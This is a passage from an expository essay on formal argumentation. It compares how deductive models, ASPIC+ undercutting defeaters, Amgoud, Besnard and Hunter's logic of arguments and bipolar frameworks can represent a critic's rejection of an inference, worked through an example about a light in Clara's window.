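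Two reasonable denials can contradict each other when they are formalised as denied conditionals. Somebody might say that a light (l) doesn't show that Clara is at home (h), and that her being at home doesn't show that there is a light. Both remarks are sensible, since she may go out with the lamp on or stay in with it off. As denied conditionals, however, they become "l and not h" and "h and not l", which are contradictory. Besnard and Hunter's example about the Pope, which concerns a dispute over whether a man called Slaney was in St-Malo, relies on the same effect. It contains two denials, one that Quiniou is right if Robin is, and the other that Robin is right if Slaney was there. The first entails that Robin is right and the second that she is not. Besnard and Hunter use the example to show why supports must be consistent.

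Reply (c) does even worse. The obvious way to formalize Clara's habit is ¬h → l, "if she is out, the light is on". Together with the speaker's rule l → h, this entails that she is at home, because if she were out, the light would be on, and then by the rule she would be at home. So the critic's objection supplies one of the two premises of a new argument for the speaker's claim, and this argument doesn't depend on anyone seeing the light. To attack the speaker's argument instead, the critic has to add that the habit makes l → h false, which again entails that Clara is out.

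The model handles reply (f) better, which Apothéloz's notation could not express because it has no sign for "or". The statement ¬(l ∧ (l → h)) means that the premises are not both true, without specifying which is false. Besnard and Hunter show that attacks that deny the whole support can represent all the counterarguments to an argument. Anyone who knows that Clara is out can construct such an attack, because if the claim is false, at least one premise must be. Fantl defends this position, which works equally well for a proof with two hundred premises. But even here the translation adds a commitment. If l and h are both true, then so is l → h, and no premise is false. A critic who gives reply (f) must therefore deny that both the light is on and Clara is at home, although he may suspect only that a true claim has a bad argument.

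| Reply | What the critic denies in the deductive model | What follows from the denial |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | l | Nothing about whether Clara is at home |
| (b) | h | At least one of the speaker's premises is false |
| (c) | l → h, with the habit as the reason | The light is on and Clara is out |
| (d) | l → h, with no reason but itself | The light is on and Clara is out |
| (e) | l → h, while asserting h | A contradiction |
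| (f) | l and l → h taken together | The light is off or Clara is out |

A defender of the model can reply that the hidden premise should be a rule about all evenings, "on every evening when there is light, Clara is at home," rather than l → h. Denying this rule means only that on some evening there was light and Clara was out. That is compatible with her being at home tonight, so reply (e) is consistent again. This is the best repair available, but the denial is now too weak. It would be true if Clara had gone out and left a lamp on just once in ten years, and a critic who says that a light is no reason to think she is at home means much more. The speaker might even accept such an exception and keep the argument, because she only meant that Clara is usually at home when there is light. But the speaker cannot use that weaker rule as the hidden premise, because the rule and the light do not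 entail that Clara is at home tonight, so the second condition fails.

Attaching a probability to l → h doesn't help either. Suppose the window is lit on one evening in ten and Clara is at home on half of those evenings, so the probability that she is at home given a light is 50 percent. But l → h is false only when there is a light and she is out, which happens on one evening in twenty, so its probability is 95 percent. That figure is high mostly because the window is usually dark. Prakken and de Winter make the same objection to a deductive reading of the medical example, where the relevant probability is that of a cold given the symptoms.

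### Matching the linguists' forms to AI attacks

Amgoud and Prade compared the two traditions in a table that matches Apothéloz's forms to the types of attack used in AI, though one entry has no match. They also complain that the matching loses information, because it maps objections made with different intentions to the same type of attack.

The advice to buy the same car as Peter because it is comfortable shows how this happens. One critic thinks comfort is irrelevant to choosing a car. Another cares about comfort but thinks the price outweighs it. A deductive model represents both as denying "if the car is comfortable, you should buy it". This is fairly accurate for the critic who worries about the price, since she thinks that the car is comfortable and that her friend should not buy it. The critic who finds comfort irrelevant may have no view about whether to buy the car, and might even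 recommend it for its brakes. The speaker also needs to answer them differently, by defending the importance of comfort to the first and discussing money with the second.

Amgoud and Prade's verdict applies to the definition of argument they chose for the comparison, under which a consistent, minimal set of statements must entail the claim. Other formal models can treat rejection differently. For example, if a system gives the inference from the light to Clara being in a name, so that other arguments can attack it, a critic can object to that inference without saying that she is out.

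## Undercutting attacks in structured argumentation

An object that looks red usually is red, but red lights can make things look red when they are not. Someone who learns that an object is under red lights can therefore no longer infer its colour from its appearance. Red things look red under red light too, so the lights are no evidence that the object isn't red. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, uses this case to show that an inference can fail without any evidence against its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher Roderick Chisholm with an earlier version, which Pollock developed into a general theory.

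In Pollock's terms, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. Pollock expresses this connection as a conditional, such as "the object would not look red unless it were red". In Clara's case, the conditional is "there would be no light from her window unless she were at home". Her habit of leaving the light on is a reason to deny this, because it means the light would be on even if she were out. Denying the conditional doesn't imply that she is out, whereas denying the hidden rule in the deductive model did.

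Testimony can be undercut in the same way. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines that Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This is no reason to doubt that Herbert made the claim. It is also no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent man can be right by accident. Pollock adds that rebutting is symmetrical and undercutting is not. The news that Clara is on holiday and the light in her window are evidence against each other, but the light is not evidence against her habit.

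### Rules with names

ASPIC+ is a framework for building argumentation systems in which critics can attack inferences as well as statements. It specifies what arguments contain and which ones defeat which, and then applies Dung's definitions to the resulting graph. Its user has to supply five things:

- a logical language with a negation sign, ¬
- strict rules, written p → q, where anyone who accepts p must accept q no matter what
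- defeasible rules, written p ⇒ q, where p only creates a presumption in favour of q
- a knowledge base of axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which anyone can
- a naming function n, which assigns to a defeasible rule r a sentence n(r) meaning "rule r is applicable"

The last item, the rule's name, is the important one for rejection. In the deductive model, l → h was a sentence, so a critic could deny it. In ASPIC+, rules are not sentences of the language, so nobody can assert or deny them, but a critic can deny a rule's name. Prakken notes that the user may leave a defeasible rule unnamed, and then nobody can attack that step.

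Every member of the knowledge base is an argument for itself. Applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments produces a longer argument, with the earlier ones as subarguments. Argument A attacks argument B if A's conclusion contradicts an ordinary premise of B (undermining), the conclusion of a defeasible step in B (rebutting), or the name of a defeasible rule that B uses (undercutting).

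An attack that succeeds is a defeat. Undermining and rebutting attacks succeed unless a ranking of arguments, which the user also supplies, places the attacker strictly below the part it attacks. Undercutting attacks always succeed. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, explain this difference by the purpose of rankings. If one argument concludes that Tweety flies because she is a bird, and another that she doesn't because she is a penguin, a ranking can settle the conflict in favour of the more specific rule. In the red light example, no argument concludes that the object is not red, so there is no second conclusion to rank. The undercutting argument already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, and a ranking that overruled it would contradict that preference.

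That is convincing when the undercutting argument is well founded. But suppose the speaker has watched Clara's window for years, and the critic has only heard a rumour about her habit. The speaker's argument can rank far above the critic's and still be defeated. Someone has to attack the rumour to reinstate the speaker's argument, and the ranking matters only once they do.

### Clara's argument step by step

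As before, l stands for the light from her window, h for Clara's being at home and k for her habit of leaving the light on. The speaker uses the rule r₁, l ⇒ h. The critic who gives reply (c) uses the rule r₂, k ⇒ ¬n(r₁), which says that given her habit, r₁ does not apply. With l and k as ordinary premises, there are four arguments:

| Argument | How it is built | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Premise | l |
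| A₂ | A₁ and rule r₁ | h |
| B₁ | Premise | k |
| B₂ | B₁ and rule r₂ | ¬n(r₁) |

The only attack is from B₂, which undercuts A₂. The grounded set then takes two steps to compute.

1. Nothing attacks A₁, B₁ or B₂, so all three are in the set.
2. A₂ could join only if some argument in the set defeated B₂. None does, so A₂ stays out and there is nothing more to add.

The accepted conclusions are that there is light, that Clara has this habit, and that the rule does not apply. Neither h nor ¬h is among them. The light no longer supports the claim, but the reason is still accepted, which is the correct verdict on reply (c). Dung's graph could not produce this verdict because it had no separate node for the reason.

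The third person's earlier point that Clara gave up the habit when she saw her electricity bill adds an argument that undermines the premise k. But k also rebuts the new argument, since their conclusions contradict each other. If neither is stronger, the grounded set contains neither, and A₂ stays out of it because no accepted argument defeats B₂. If the argument about the bill is stronger, it defeats B₁ and B₂, and the speaker's argument is accepted again.

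Undercutting can also defend a claim. In *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, Yu, van der Torre and Markovich describe a custody dispute in which a child psychologist says that most ten-year-olds know what they want, while public opinion is that they don't. A party who answers that public opinion is unreliable undercuts the opposing argument, and if nobody disputes that answer, the psychologist's claim stands.

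However, undercutting in ASPIC+ is all or nothing. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* also counts a reduction in support as defeat. If Clara leaves the light on half the times she goes out, seeing it on multiplies the odds that she is at home by 1.8 instead of nine. The light is then still weak evidence. An undercutting attack would remove it entirely, and the only way to keep it as a weaker argument is to leave the rule alone and lower the argument's rank.

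### A bare rejection as a premise

The critic who gives reply (d), "A light is no reason to think she is at home", offers nothing from which to build an argument like B₂. It might seem that ASPIC+ cannot express his reply, but its definitions do allow it:

1. The language contains n(r₁) and the negation of each of its sentences, so ¬n(r₁) is a sentence.
2. The knowledge base may contain any sentences of the language, so ¬n(r₁) can be an ordinary premise.
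3. A premise is an argument for itself, so there is an argument D whose only premise and conclusion are ¬n(r₁).
4. D's conclusion contradicts n(r₁), so D undercuts A₂.

Premises about which rules apply are not unusual. In one of Prakken's examples, an economist says that lowering taxes increases productivity, and a critic replies that the economist has political ambitions, which usually make people unreliable about taxes. One of the critic's premises is that the rule for trusting experts does not apply to unreliable people. The critic also gives a reason why the rule does not apply to this economist, although no definition requires him to.

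With l and ¬n(r₁) as the only premises, the grounded set contains A₁ and D. The reason is accepted and the claim is left open, as reply (d) requires. To model reply (e), "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it", we add the premise that Clara has just answered the doorbell and a rule that leads from this to h. The new argument for h uses a different rule, so D does not attack it. The grounded set now contains the arguments for the light, the rejection, the doorbell and the claim that Clara is at home, and leaves out only the inference from the light.

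In the deductive model, reply (e) was a contradiction. ASPIC+ avoids the contradiction because n(r₁) has no logical connection to l or h unless someone adds one. For these two replies, the defenders of ASPIC+ are therefore right that undercutting closes the gap between refuting a reason and rejecting an argument.

It does so by turning a rejection into an assertion. Whoever accepts D accepts the conclusion that the rule does not apply. A critic who declines to draw the inference, without claiming that it fails, still has nothing to put into the knowledge base. A rejection is one more argument, and its conclusion uses ordinary negation rather than the separate negation that some logics have for rejecting.

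### Should an unexplained rejection count?

The bare rejection also wins automatically, as it did in Dung's framework. Ranking it below every other argument doesn't prevent this, because an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. The speaker has to argue for n(r₁), for instance by saying that Clara is careful about electricity. This argument and D then attack each other, and the speaker's original argument is accepted again only if her defence outranks the bare rejection; equal strength is not enough.

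Defenders of ASPIC+ can answer that an unexplained rejection should not count, so nobody should put ¬n(r₁) into the knowledge base without a reason. This answer fits Modgil and Prakken's account of a defeasible rule, which says that people must accept the rule's conclusion "if there are no good reasons not to accept it", because reply (d) gives no reason. The answer also fits Pollock's later description of an undercutting defeater as a reason to think that the premises do not guarantee the conclusion under the present circumstances.

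Dialogue rules can enforce the same policy. In a simple system Prakken describes, when one participant asks "why?" about the other's statement, the other must give a ground for it or retract it. Yu and colleagues describe a protocol called Fatio, in which anyone who asserts something takes on a public obligation to justify it if questioned. If the speaker asks the critic why a light is no reason, the critic must either withdraw or give a ground such as Clara's habit, which turns reply (d) into reply (c).

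This policy is reasonable when the rule deserves a presumption in its favour. Pollock's own rules cover perception, memory, induction and similar reasoning, and someone who rejects what another person reports seeing ought to say why. But ASPIC+ leaves the choice of rules to its user. Suppose the speaker had said, "Clara is at home. I am wearing a red scarf," and the system contained a rule for inferring the first sentence from the second. "A scarf is no reason to think she is at home" would then be a complete and correct answer. Ignoring it until the critic explains himself would require him to give reasons against a rule that nobody has given reasons for. The rule about the light falls between these cases, since most people would accept it but the speaker has not defended it either.

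### Exceptions and bad rules

Replies (c) and (d) differ in more than whether they give a ground. The critic who gives (c) can accept that lights are normally a good sign that people are at home and claim only that Clara is an exception, while the critic who gives (d) may think that lights are never a good sign. In the encoding above, both critics conclude ¬n(r₁), so the encoding does not distinguish the claim that r₁ does not apply here from the claim that lights are never a reason to think someone is at home.

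More detailed names can distinguish the two critics' objections. Prakken gives the example of a rule that birds fly, applied to Tweety, a penguin, and to Polly, a bird about which nothing else is known. If the rule has a single name, denying that it applies to Tweety also blocks the conclusion that Polly flies. So he gives each application its own name, which lets a critic block one without blocking the other. With a name for each person and evening, the first critic can deny that the rule applies to Clara tonight, and the second can deny that it applies to anyone on any evening.

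A second solution is to state the generalisation as a premise. According to Prakken, some philosophers regard everyday generalisations as licences to infer, which no sentence can express, while many logicians prefer to express them as sentences with a special conditional, "if p, then usually q". This conditional is weaker than the classical "if", so denying it does not mean that p is true and q false. The system then needs only one general defeasible rule, which infers q from p and "if p, then usually q". Pollock also recommends stating such background premises in full. The critic who gives reply (d) can now deny the premise "if there is light, Clara is usually at home", and the critic who gives reply (c) can accept it and undercut its application tonight.

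This matches what the two critics mean, but it changes who wins. The bare denial of the premise and the premise attack each other. If neither is stronger, the grounded set contains only the light, and the dispute about the generalisation is unresolved. If the speaker's premise is stronger, her argument survives. The same critic would have beaten it outright if the modeller had written the generalisation as a rule. The speaker's two sentences about Clara don't determine whether the generalisation should be a premise or a rule.

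### Why nobody can attack a strict inference

All of this requires the step from the light to Clara to be defeasible. The function n names only defeasible rules, so no argument can undercut a strict rule. Nor can an argument directly rebut the conclusion of a strict step. The first reason for these restrictions, which also favoured the deductive model, is that anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid inference has to deny a premise.

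The second reason comes from the rationality postulates that Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed for argumentation systems. One postulate, strict closure, requires that if someone accepts certain conclusions, they also accept whatever follows from them by strict rules. Another, indirect consistency, requires that no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules. An undercutting attack on a strict rule would violate strict closure, since someone could accept p and the rule p → q and still not accept q.

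The reason is less obvious for rebutting attacks, and Prakken illustrates it with a man who wears a ring and loves parties. The ring suggests he is married, and the parties suggest he is a bachelor. Strict rules lead from "married" to "not a bachelor" and from "bachelor" to "not married". Suppose that arguments could attack the conclusions of these strict steps and that all arguments were equally strong. The argument for "married" would then defeat the argument for "not married", and the argument for "bachelor" would defeat the one for "not a bachelor". The arguments for "married" and "bachelor" would not attack each other, because neither sentence is literally the negation of the other. Together they would defend themselves against all attackers, and a complete set would contain both.

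This cannot happen under the ban. The argument for "not married" still attacks the argument for "married", which can no longer attack it back. The two defeasible conclusions therefore need a strict step to defend themselves, and any set that contains such a step cannot contain both of them. The ban is not essential for the grounded set, however. Even without it, the grounded set in this example contains only the ring and the parties, and Caminada and Amgoud proved that the postulates hold for grounded sets in general under the usual conditions.

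The ban causes no harm if every strict rule is valid, but the user chooses these rules too. If the speaker writes l → h as a strict rule, replies (c), (d) and (e) can no longer attack her inference, and a critic can only dispute the premise about the light. The same happens when someone presents a mistaken proof step as a strict inference. The right objection is then "That does not follow", but ASPIC+ does not allow it as an attack, because the definitions assume that somebody has already checked the strict rules.

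### A flaw without a location

Reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what", is harder still to represent, because every attack must contradict a particular premise, conclusion or rule name. Prakken recounts an example by Caminada and colleagues in which this requirement causes trouble in an ordinary conversation. John says that Bob will attend two conferences because both have accepted his papers. Mary replies that Bob's budget of £1000 covers only one foreign trip. John's conclusion that Bob will attend both follows strictly from two defeasible conclusions, one for each conference, so Mary cannot attack it directly. She has to argue that Bob will miss one particular conference because he will attend the other, although she does not know which he will choose.

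Caminada and colleagues would let Mary attack the combined conclusion. Prakken proposes a more limited exception, allowing such an attack when a strict step combines at least two fallible arguments. He motivates it with a lottery that has a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. He argues that deduction preserves truth but does not always preserve the reasonableness of a belief, because small doubts add up. If each of the two hundred steps in a proof has an independent 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only about 13 percent.

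Pollock rejects the first half of this. If someone were justified in believing that a ticket will lose, buying it for a dollar would be irrational whatever the prize. Yet a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars is a good purchase at that price. He concludes that people are justified in believing only that each ticket will very probably lose. On either view, a critic can have good reason to doubt a long argument without objecting to any particular step. But Mary and the lottery player both have evidence against a conclusion, while the critic who gives reply (f) may have none.

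The critic could try adding a disjunction as a premise, "either there is no light from her window, or the rule does not apply". If the strict rules include classical logic, this premise and the premise that there is a light together yield ¬n(r₁), which undercuts the speaker's argument. The grounded set then includes the light but excludes the inference, even though the critic did not say that the inference was at fault. This is because the light is stated as a premise, while the rule's applicability is only a default that no premise supports.

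To treat the two equally, the modeller can add n(r₁) as a premise of the same strength as l, rank the disjunction above both, and admit only arguments with consistent premises. The grounded set then contains the disjunction but leaves open whether there is light, whether the rule applies and where Clara is, which is the correct result for reply (f). This result depends on attacks from two arguments, "there is light, so the rule does not apply" and "the rule applies, so there is no light". The critic believes neither, much as Mary had no view about which conference Bob would miss. For a long proof, the system would construct one such argument for every premise and every defeasible step, each concluding that one part is wrong by assuming that all the others are sound.

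## A logic in which a rejection is a formula

Argument mining programs find arguments in ordinary text, such as news articles and online discussions, and need a format for representing them. Amgoud, Besnard and Hunter (2015), in *Representing and Reasoning about Arguments Mined from Texts and Dialogues*, found neither of the two usual formats suitable, because Dung's graphs do not separate the reason from the claim and deductive arguments need premises that people usually leave out. They therefore turned Apothéloz's notation into a formal language and added rules for deriving arguments and rejections from one another. A rejection is itself a formula in this language, whereas in ASPIC+ a critic rejects an inference by denying the name of a rule.

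### The language and its two negations

Every formula has the form (−)R(y) : (−)C(x), where the minus signs are optional. This is Apothéloz's notation with the reason written first. The contents x and y can be formulas of the same form or ordinary statements, including compound ones with "and" or "or". The sign ¬ now negates contents, and the minus sign negates only the functions R and C.

A formula is an argument if its R has no minus sign and a rejection if it has one. The definition does not require y to support x. "Ice on its wings could cause a plane to crash" is an argument. The inference that Tim and Jack, who had fallen out, are friends again because Clara saw them jogging together is also an argument, although it reasons from effect to cause. Terrible arguments count too, since the aim is to record what people wrote.

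In slides for a 2016 talk, also titled *Foundations for a Logic of Arguments*, the same three researchers apply the language to a BBC text about Heathrow airport. One passage gives the view that the airport is over-stretched, so any problem causes knock-on delays, and that it therefore needs extra capacity to keep up with its rivals. All of this is a reason for the main claim, that Heathrow needs more capacity, and the formula is R(R(R(z₁) : C(z₂)) : C(z₃)) : C(x₁). A mining program could first find the outermost reason and claim, then look for others inside them.

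The position of the minus sign changes what a formula means. Suppose a couple is deciding whether to buy a red car. The formula −R(red) : C(buy) means that the car's being red is no reason to buy it. Someone can say this and still argue for buying the car because it is economical and spacious. The formula R(red) : −C(buy) means that the car's being red is a reason not to conclude that they should buy it, perhaps because they dislike red.

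### Four grounds for rejecting an argument

Amgoud and colleagues list four grounds for rejecting an argument. Three of their examples are about whether Carl will fail his exams.

| Ground | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is true but irrelevant | Cloudy weather is no reason to conclude that Carl will fail. | −R(cloudy) : C(fail) |
| The reason is true and relevant but not sufficient | One person recommends a car because it is fast, and another answers, "If it's affordable!" | R(R(fast ∧ affordable) : C(buy)) : C(−R(fast) : C(buy)) |
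| The reason is false | One person says that Carl will fail because of stress, and another answers that he is not stressed at all. | R(¬stressed) : C(−R(stressed) : C(fail)) |
| Reason and claim are both true, but the claim has a different reason | Carl will fail because of stress, so it is not because he did not work hard. | R(R(stressed) : C(fail)) : C(−R(¬worked) : C(fail)) |

The remark about the weather is a bare rejection. In the other three formulas, the rejection is the claim of a larger argument, and only that argument's reason shows the critic's ground.

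This list makes refuting a reason one way of rejecting an argument, which is natural if only true statements can be reasons. But the paper also allows hypothetical reasons. Someone who knows that Carl is perfectly calm can agree that stress would be a reason to expect him to fail. Similarly, the critic who gives reply (a), "That is not her window", does not dispute that lights can be evidence. The formula −R(y) : C(x) does not show whether y fails to be a reason because it is false or because it would not support x even if it were true.

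On the first three grounds, the authors follow Apothéloz and hold that rejecting an argument also blocks its conclusion. They exempt the fourth ground, where the critic accepts the claim, and describe such a rejection as less a counterargument than a better argument for the same conclusion. This exemption covers the critic who has just rung Clara's doorbell. However, a rejection has the same form on all four grounds, so a program would need the surrounding argument to determine when the exemption applies.

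### Encoding the replies about Clara

As before, l stands for the light, h for Clara being at home and k for her habit of leaving the light on. Let b mean that she has just answered the doorbell. The speaker's argument is R(l) : C(h).

| Reply | Formula |
|---|---|
| (c) "She leaves the light on when she goes out." | R(k) : C(−R(l) : C(h)) |
| (d) "A light is no reason to think she is at home." | −R(l) : C(h) |
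| (e) "She is at home, but the light is not what shows it." | −R(l) : C(h), together with R(b) : C(h) |

Reply (d) needs no hidden premise or named rule, and it leaves open both whether the light is on and where Clara is. Reply (e) needs two formulas because the language has no "and" for joining arguments. In (e), the critic must also give a reason for thinking that Clara is at home, because h can occur inside a formula but is not a formula by itself.

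The example about stress is about causes, so encoding reply (e) the same way, with the doorbell as the reason for rejecting the light, would be a mistake. Clara's answering the door does not make the light worse evidence. The colon in the notation stands for both causal and evidential links.

### Deriving one formula from another

The rules determine what else people are committed to if they hold certain arguments and rejections. Two consistency rules apply to any statement x:

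- From R(y) : C(x), infer −R(y) : −C(x). If y is a reason for concluding x, it is not a reason for not concluding x.
- From R(y) : C(x), infer R(y) : −C(¬x). If y is a reason for concluding x, it is a reason for not concluding that x is false.

A meta-rule also makes new rules from old ones. It swaps a rule's premise and conclusion and reverses the sign in front of each R, provided that the premise and conclusion have the same reason. If holding one formula commits someone to another, then anyone who denies the second has to deny the first. Applied to the first consistency rule, the meta-rule lets us infer −R(y) : C(x) from R(y) : −C(x). So a buyer who thinks red is a reason not to buy the car must agree that red is not a reason to buy it, but the converse does not hold.

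With these rules, we can derive a consequence of the speaker's argument about Clara:

1. R(l) : C(h). This is the speaker's argument.
2. R(l) : −C(¬h). This follows from line 1 by the second consistency rule.
3. −R(l) : C(¬h). This follows from line 2 by the reversed rule, with ¬h in place of x.

The speaker therefore has to deny that the light is a reason to think Clara is out. Line 3 depends on the first consistency rule, which is the assumption behind the square of opposition. The full restaurant example is a problem for that rule here too.

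Further rules make up a system called indicative reasoning, one of several that the language allows. One of these rules, Exportation, simplifies nested arguments. If sunny weather is a reason to conclude that rain will lead to a rainbow, then sun and rain together are a reason to expect a rainbow.

### Why the system leaves out familiar rules

Transitivity would mean that if z is a reason for y and y is a reason for x, then z is a reason for x. If Paul's car is broken, that is a reason to think it is in the car park at work, and if it is in the car park, that is a reason to think he is in his office. But the car being broken is no reason to think he is in his office. In Clara's case, her habit is a reason to expect a light, and the light is a reason to think she is at home. Transitivity would therefore turn the critic's objection into an argument for the speaker's claim, similar to what happened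 in the deductive model.

Reflexivity would make every statement a reason for itself. Amgoud and colleagues leave it out because a thing does not normally cause itself, and the 2016 slides add the example "I should have a pay rise", which does not justify itself. Some statements can still be reasons for themselves under one of the remaining rules, Mutual Support. It allows two statements that are reasons for each other to replace one another as reasons for any statement. If a light is a reason to think Clara is at home, and her being at home is a reason to expect a light, the rule makes the light a reason to conclude that there is a light.

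The system also does not treat one statement as a reason for another just because the second follows logically from the first. In classical logic, "if I am in London, I am in England" follows from the denial of "if I am in England, I am in Paris", because that denial is true only if I am in England. But nobody would offer the denial as a reason for believing that if I am in London, I am in England.

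One also cannot combine two conclusions that have the same reason. If Paul is standing in the road and a car is coming, that is a reason to move forward and a reason to move back, but not a reason to do both.

### Blocking a reason and blocking a conclusion

Several European countries have good economies, which may be a reason not to conclude that a crisis in Spain is a reason for the euro to fall. This blocks that reason but not the conclusion that the euro will fall, since a crisis in Germany might make the euro fall.

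A critic can also block the conclusion without blocking the reason. Carl is smart, which is a reason not to conclude that he will fail. But if he never attended the course, that can still be a reason for him to fail, because it is a more specific fact about his chances than his intelligence. In indicative reasoning, neither kind of block implies the other.

Replies (b) and (c) differ in the same way, since Clara's holiday blocks the conclusion and her habit blocks the reason.

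### What the system leaves open

An inference in this system shows only what someone is committed to. As Amgoud and colleagues point out, a person who holds a foolish argument may be committed to further foolish ones. Suppose a program extracts both R(l) : C(h) and −R(l) : C(h) from a conversation. It can report that they contradict each other, and unlike in classical logic, the contradiction does not entail every other formula. In Dung's framework and ASPIC+, the bare rejection won automatically. Here neither side wins, because the rules do not determine whether the speaker or the critic is right.

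The same limit affects replies that do give a ground. The formula for reply (c) does not entail the rejection inside it. The critic's reason could be hypothetical, and she cannot separately assert that Clara has the habit, because k is not a formula either.

The 2015 paper also gives no semantics for indicative reasoning, meaning no rule-independent definition of when a formula is true. The authors had a three-valued semantics for an alternative system that keeps more of the classical rules, including reflexivity, but they left the problem open for their main system. Without a semantics, they could test a proposed rule only against examples.

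Reply (f), "Something is wrong with that argument, but I cannot say what", still has no formula of its own, because "or" in this language can join two statements but not a statement and a rejection. If a false statement cannot be a reason, the closest formula is −R(l) : C(h), but that formula already expresses reply (d). The authors left it to future research to combine whole arguments and rejections with words such as "or".

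### What came later

The 2017 journal article *Foundations for a Logic of Arguments* defines arguments and the attacks and supports between them in a single formalism. The 2016 slides list seven forms of attack. Six of them target the claim, the premise or the link between them, each in a strong and a weak version. A strong attack gives a reason for concluding the opposite, and a weak one gives a reason for not concluding what the speaker concluded. In the authors' view, a weak attack on the link, such as R(k) : −C(R(l) : C(h)), captures Pollock's undercutting. The seventh form, which they call a pure reason attack, is the bare rejection −R(y) : C(x).

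However, the slides also express a rebuttal as a reason for rejecting the other argument. In the Nixon example, the argument that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican becomes a reason to conclude that his being a Quaker is not a reason to think he is one. This weakens the distinction between blocking a conclusion and blocking a reason. Someone can be sure that Nixon was not a pacifist and still think that being a Quaker is generally good evidence of pacifism.

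The slides also extend the meta-rule to rules with several premises, which yields new rejections. Under a rule called Cut, if y and z together are a reason for x, and y is a reason for z, then y alone is a reason for x. When the rule is reversed, the buyer who accepts speed and affordability together as a reason to buy a car, but rejects speed alone as a reason to buy it, must also reject speed as a reason to think the car is affordable.

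The slides list Cautious Monotonicity, one of the 2015 rules, among the rules that fail. It allowed anyone to add to a reason whatever that reason already supported. The rule fails in the example of Paul in the road because it would make "a car is coming and Paul should move back" a reason for him to move forward.

Hunter's later work on mined arguments uses other logics. In 2015, he and his co-authors thought it was not yet feasible to translate ordinary arguments into logic with all their premises. In *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps*, David and Hunter (2025) assume that language processing can translate the explicit parts, and they use a solver to find the missing ones. The solver chooses hidden rules that reproduce as many as possible of the attacks and supports found in the text.

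Their hidden rules have an exception clause. For Clara, a rule might be "if there is light, and nothing shows that she leaves it on when she goes out, conclude that she is at home". Reply (c) disables this rule. But their definitions require every attack to contradict some statement in its target, so the solver could count reply (d) as an attack only by attributing to the critic a claim that the critic didn't state and may not have meant, such as that Clara leaves the light on. In several of their examples, the exception clause is just that nothing shows the conclusion to be false. If the rule about Clara had that clause, a critic could disable it only by claiming that she is out, which would make reply (e) a contradiction again.

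*Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2026) returns to classical logic. Its rules add or delete premises, edit claims, and split or merge arguments, and a measure of gain helps choose the next rule to apply. If such a system adds l → h as the missing premise in the speaker's argument, denying the link again means that the light is on and Clara is out. Müller and colleagues avoid this by naming whole arguments, much as ASPIC+ names rules, so that a critic can oppose the inference itself.

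## Rejecting an argument because of doubt

A speaker can reject a statement without contradicting it. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (Walker, 1996) gives an example in which one person says, "There's a man in the garage," and another answers, "There's something in the garage." The answer follows logically from the first statement but still rejects it, because the second speaker accepts that something is in the garage and withholds belief that it is a man.

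Under Dung's complete sets, a person cannot withhold belief from an argument that nobody has attacked. His admissible sets allow this, but they also let someone accept a statement and ignore everything that rests on it. Müller and colleagues wanted to let people reject an argument on doubt alone, as informal theories of argument do, and their framework lies between these two kinds of set.

### Attack, support and coherence

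Müller and colleagues call it a structured bipolar argumentation framework, "bipolar" because arguments can support as well as attack each other. Its language has three parts:

- a set of sentences, with no logical structure assumed
- an incompatibility function, which lists for each sentence the sentences that nobody should accept together with it
- a naming function, which assigns to an argument a sentence meaning that one can infer its conclusion from its premises

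An argument is a set of premises with a conclusion, written ⟨{premises}, conclusion⟩. The framework takes arguments as people gave them, so any premises can go with any conclusion. The premise and conclusion can even be the same sentence. Such a minimal argument, ⟨{s}, s⟩, contains no real inference and nobody can undercut it, but it lets people accept s on its own.

One argument attacks another if its conclusion is incompatible with a premise, the conclusion or the name of the other. A set of arguments E supports an argument if each of the argument's premises is a premise or conclusion of an argument in E, so someone who accepts E has already accepted those premises.

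A coherent set is an admissible set that also respects support, in one of two senses:

- A strongly coherent set contains every argument it supports, unless it also contains undercutting information, meaning a sentence incompatible with that argument's name.
- A weakly coherent set has to contain such an argument only if it also defends it.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the difference with five arguments about a violin.

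1. Alex says it is a Stradivarius, so it is one.
2. It is a Stradivarius, so it is expensive.
3. A newspaper quotes a woman as saying that Anne-Sophie owns it, so the woman did say that.
4. The woman says that Anne-Sophie owns it, so Anne-Sophie owns it.
5. Diego says that Hilary owns it, so Hilary owns it.

Argument 1 supports argument 2, argument 3 supports argument 4, and arguments 4 and 5 attack each other. Since nothing attacks arguments 1, 2 and 3, every complete set contains them, and anyone who follows the debate has to believe that there is an expensive Stradivarius because Alex says so.

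Under weak coherence, a person can leave out argument 1, but if she accepts it she must also accept argument 2, which admissibility doesn't require. She can also accept argument 3 alone, believing that the woman made the statement while suspending judgement about who owns the violin. Argument 3 supports argument 4 but doesn't defend it, because it doesn't attack argument 5. She can therefore leave out argument 4, whereas strong coherence would require her to accept it. Of the 24 admissible sets in this example, 18 are weakly coherent, 12 are strongly coherent and only three are complete.

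More strangely, strong coherence can prevent people from accepting a claim that nobody has objected to. Suppose one person argues that there is light from Clara's window, so she is at home, and another argues that there is light, so she is out and has left it on to deter burglars. Anyone who accepts that there is light supports both arguments. Unless somebody offers a sentence that undercuts one of them, strong coherence requires anyone who supports both arguments to accept both, which is impossible because they attack each other. So nobody can accept that there is light.

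This violates directionality, the principle that one argument should affect another only if a path of attacks or supports leads from the first to the second. Here support leads from the light to the two arguments, and no path leads back. A debater could exploit this to remove any inconvenient fact by drawing two conflicting conclusions from it. Weak coherence satisfies directionality. The light alone defends neither argument, so a person can accept the light without accepting either one.

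### Doubting the light and doubting the step

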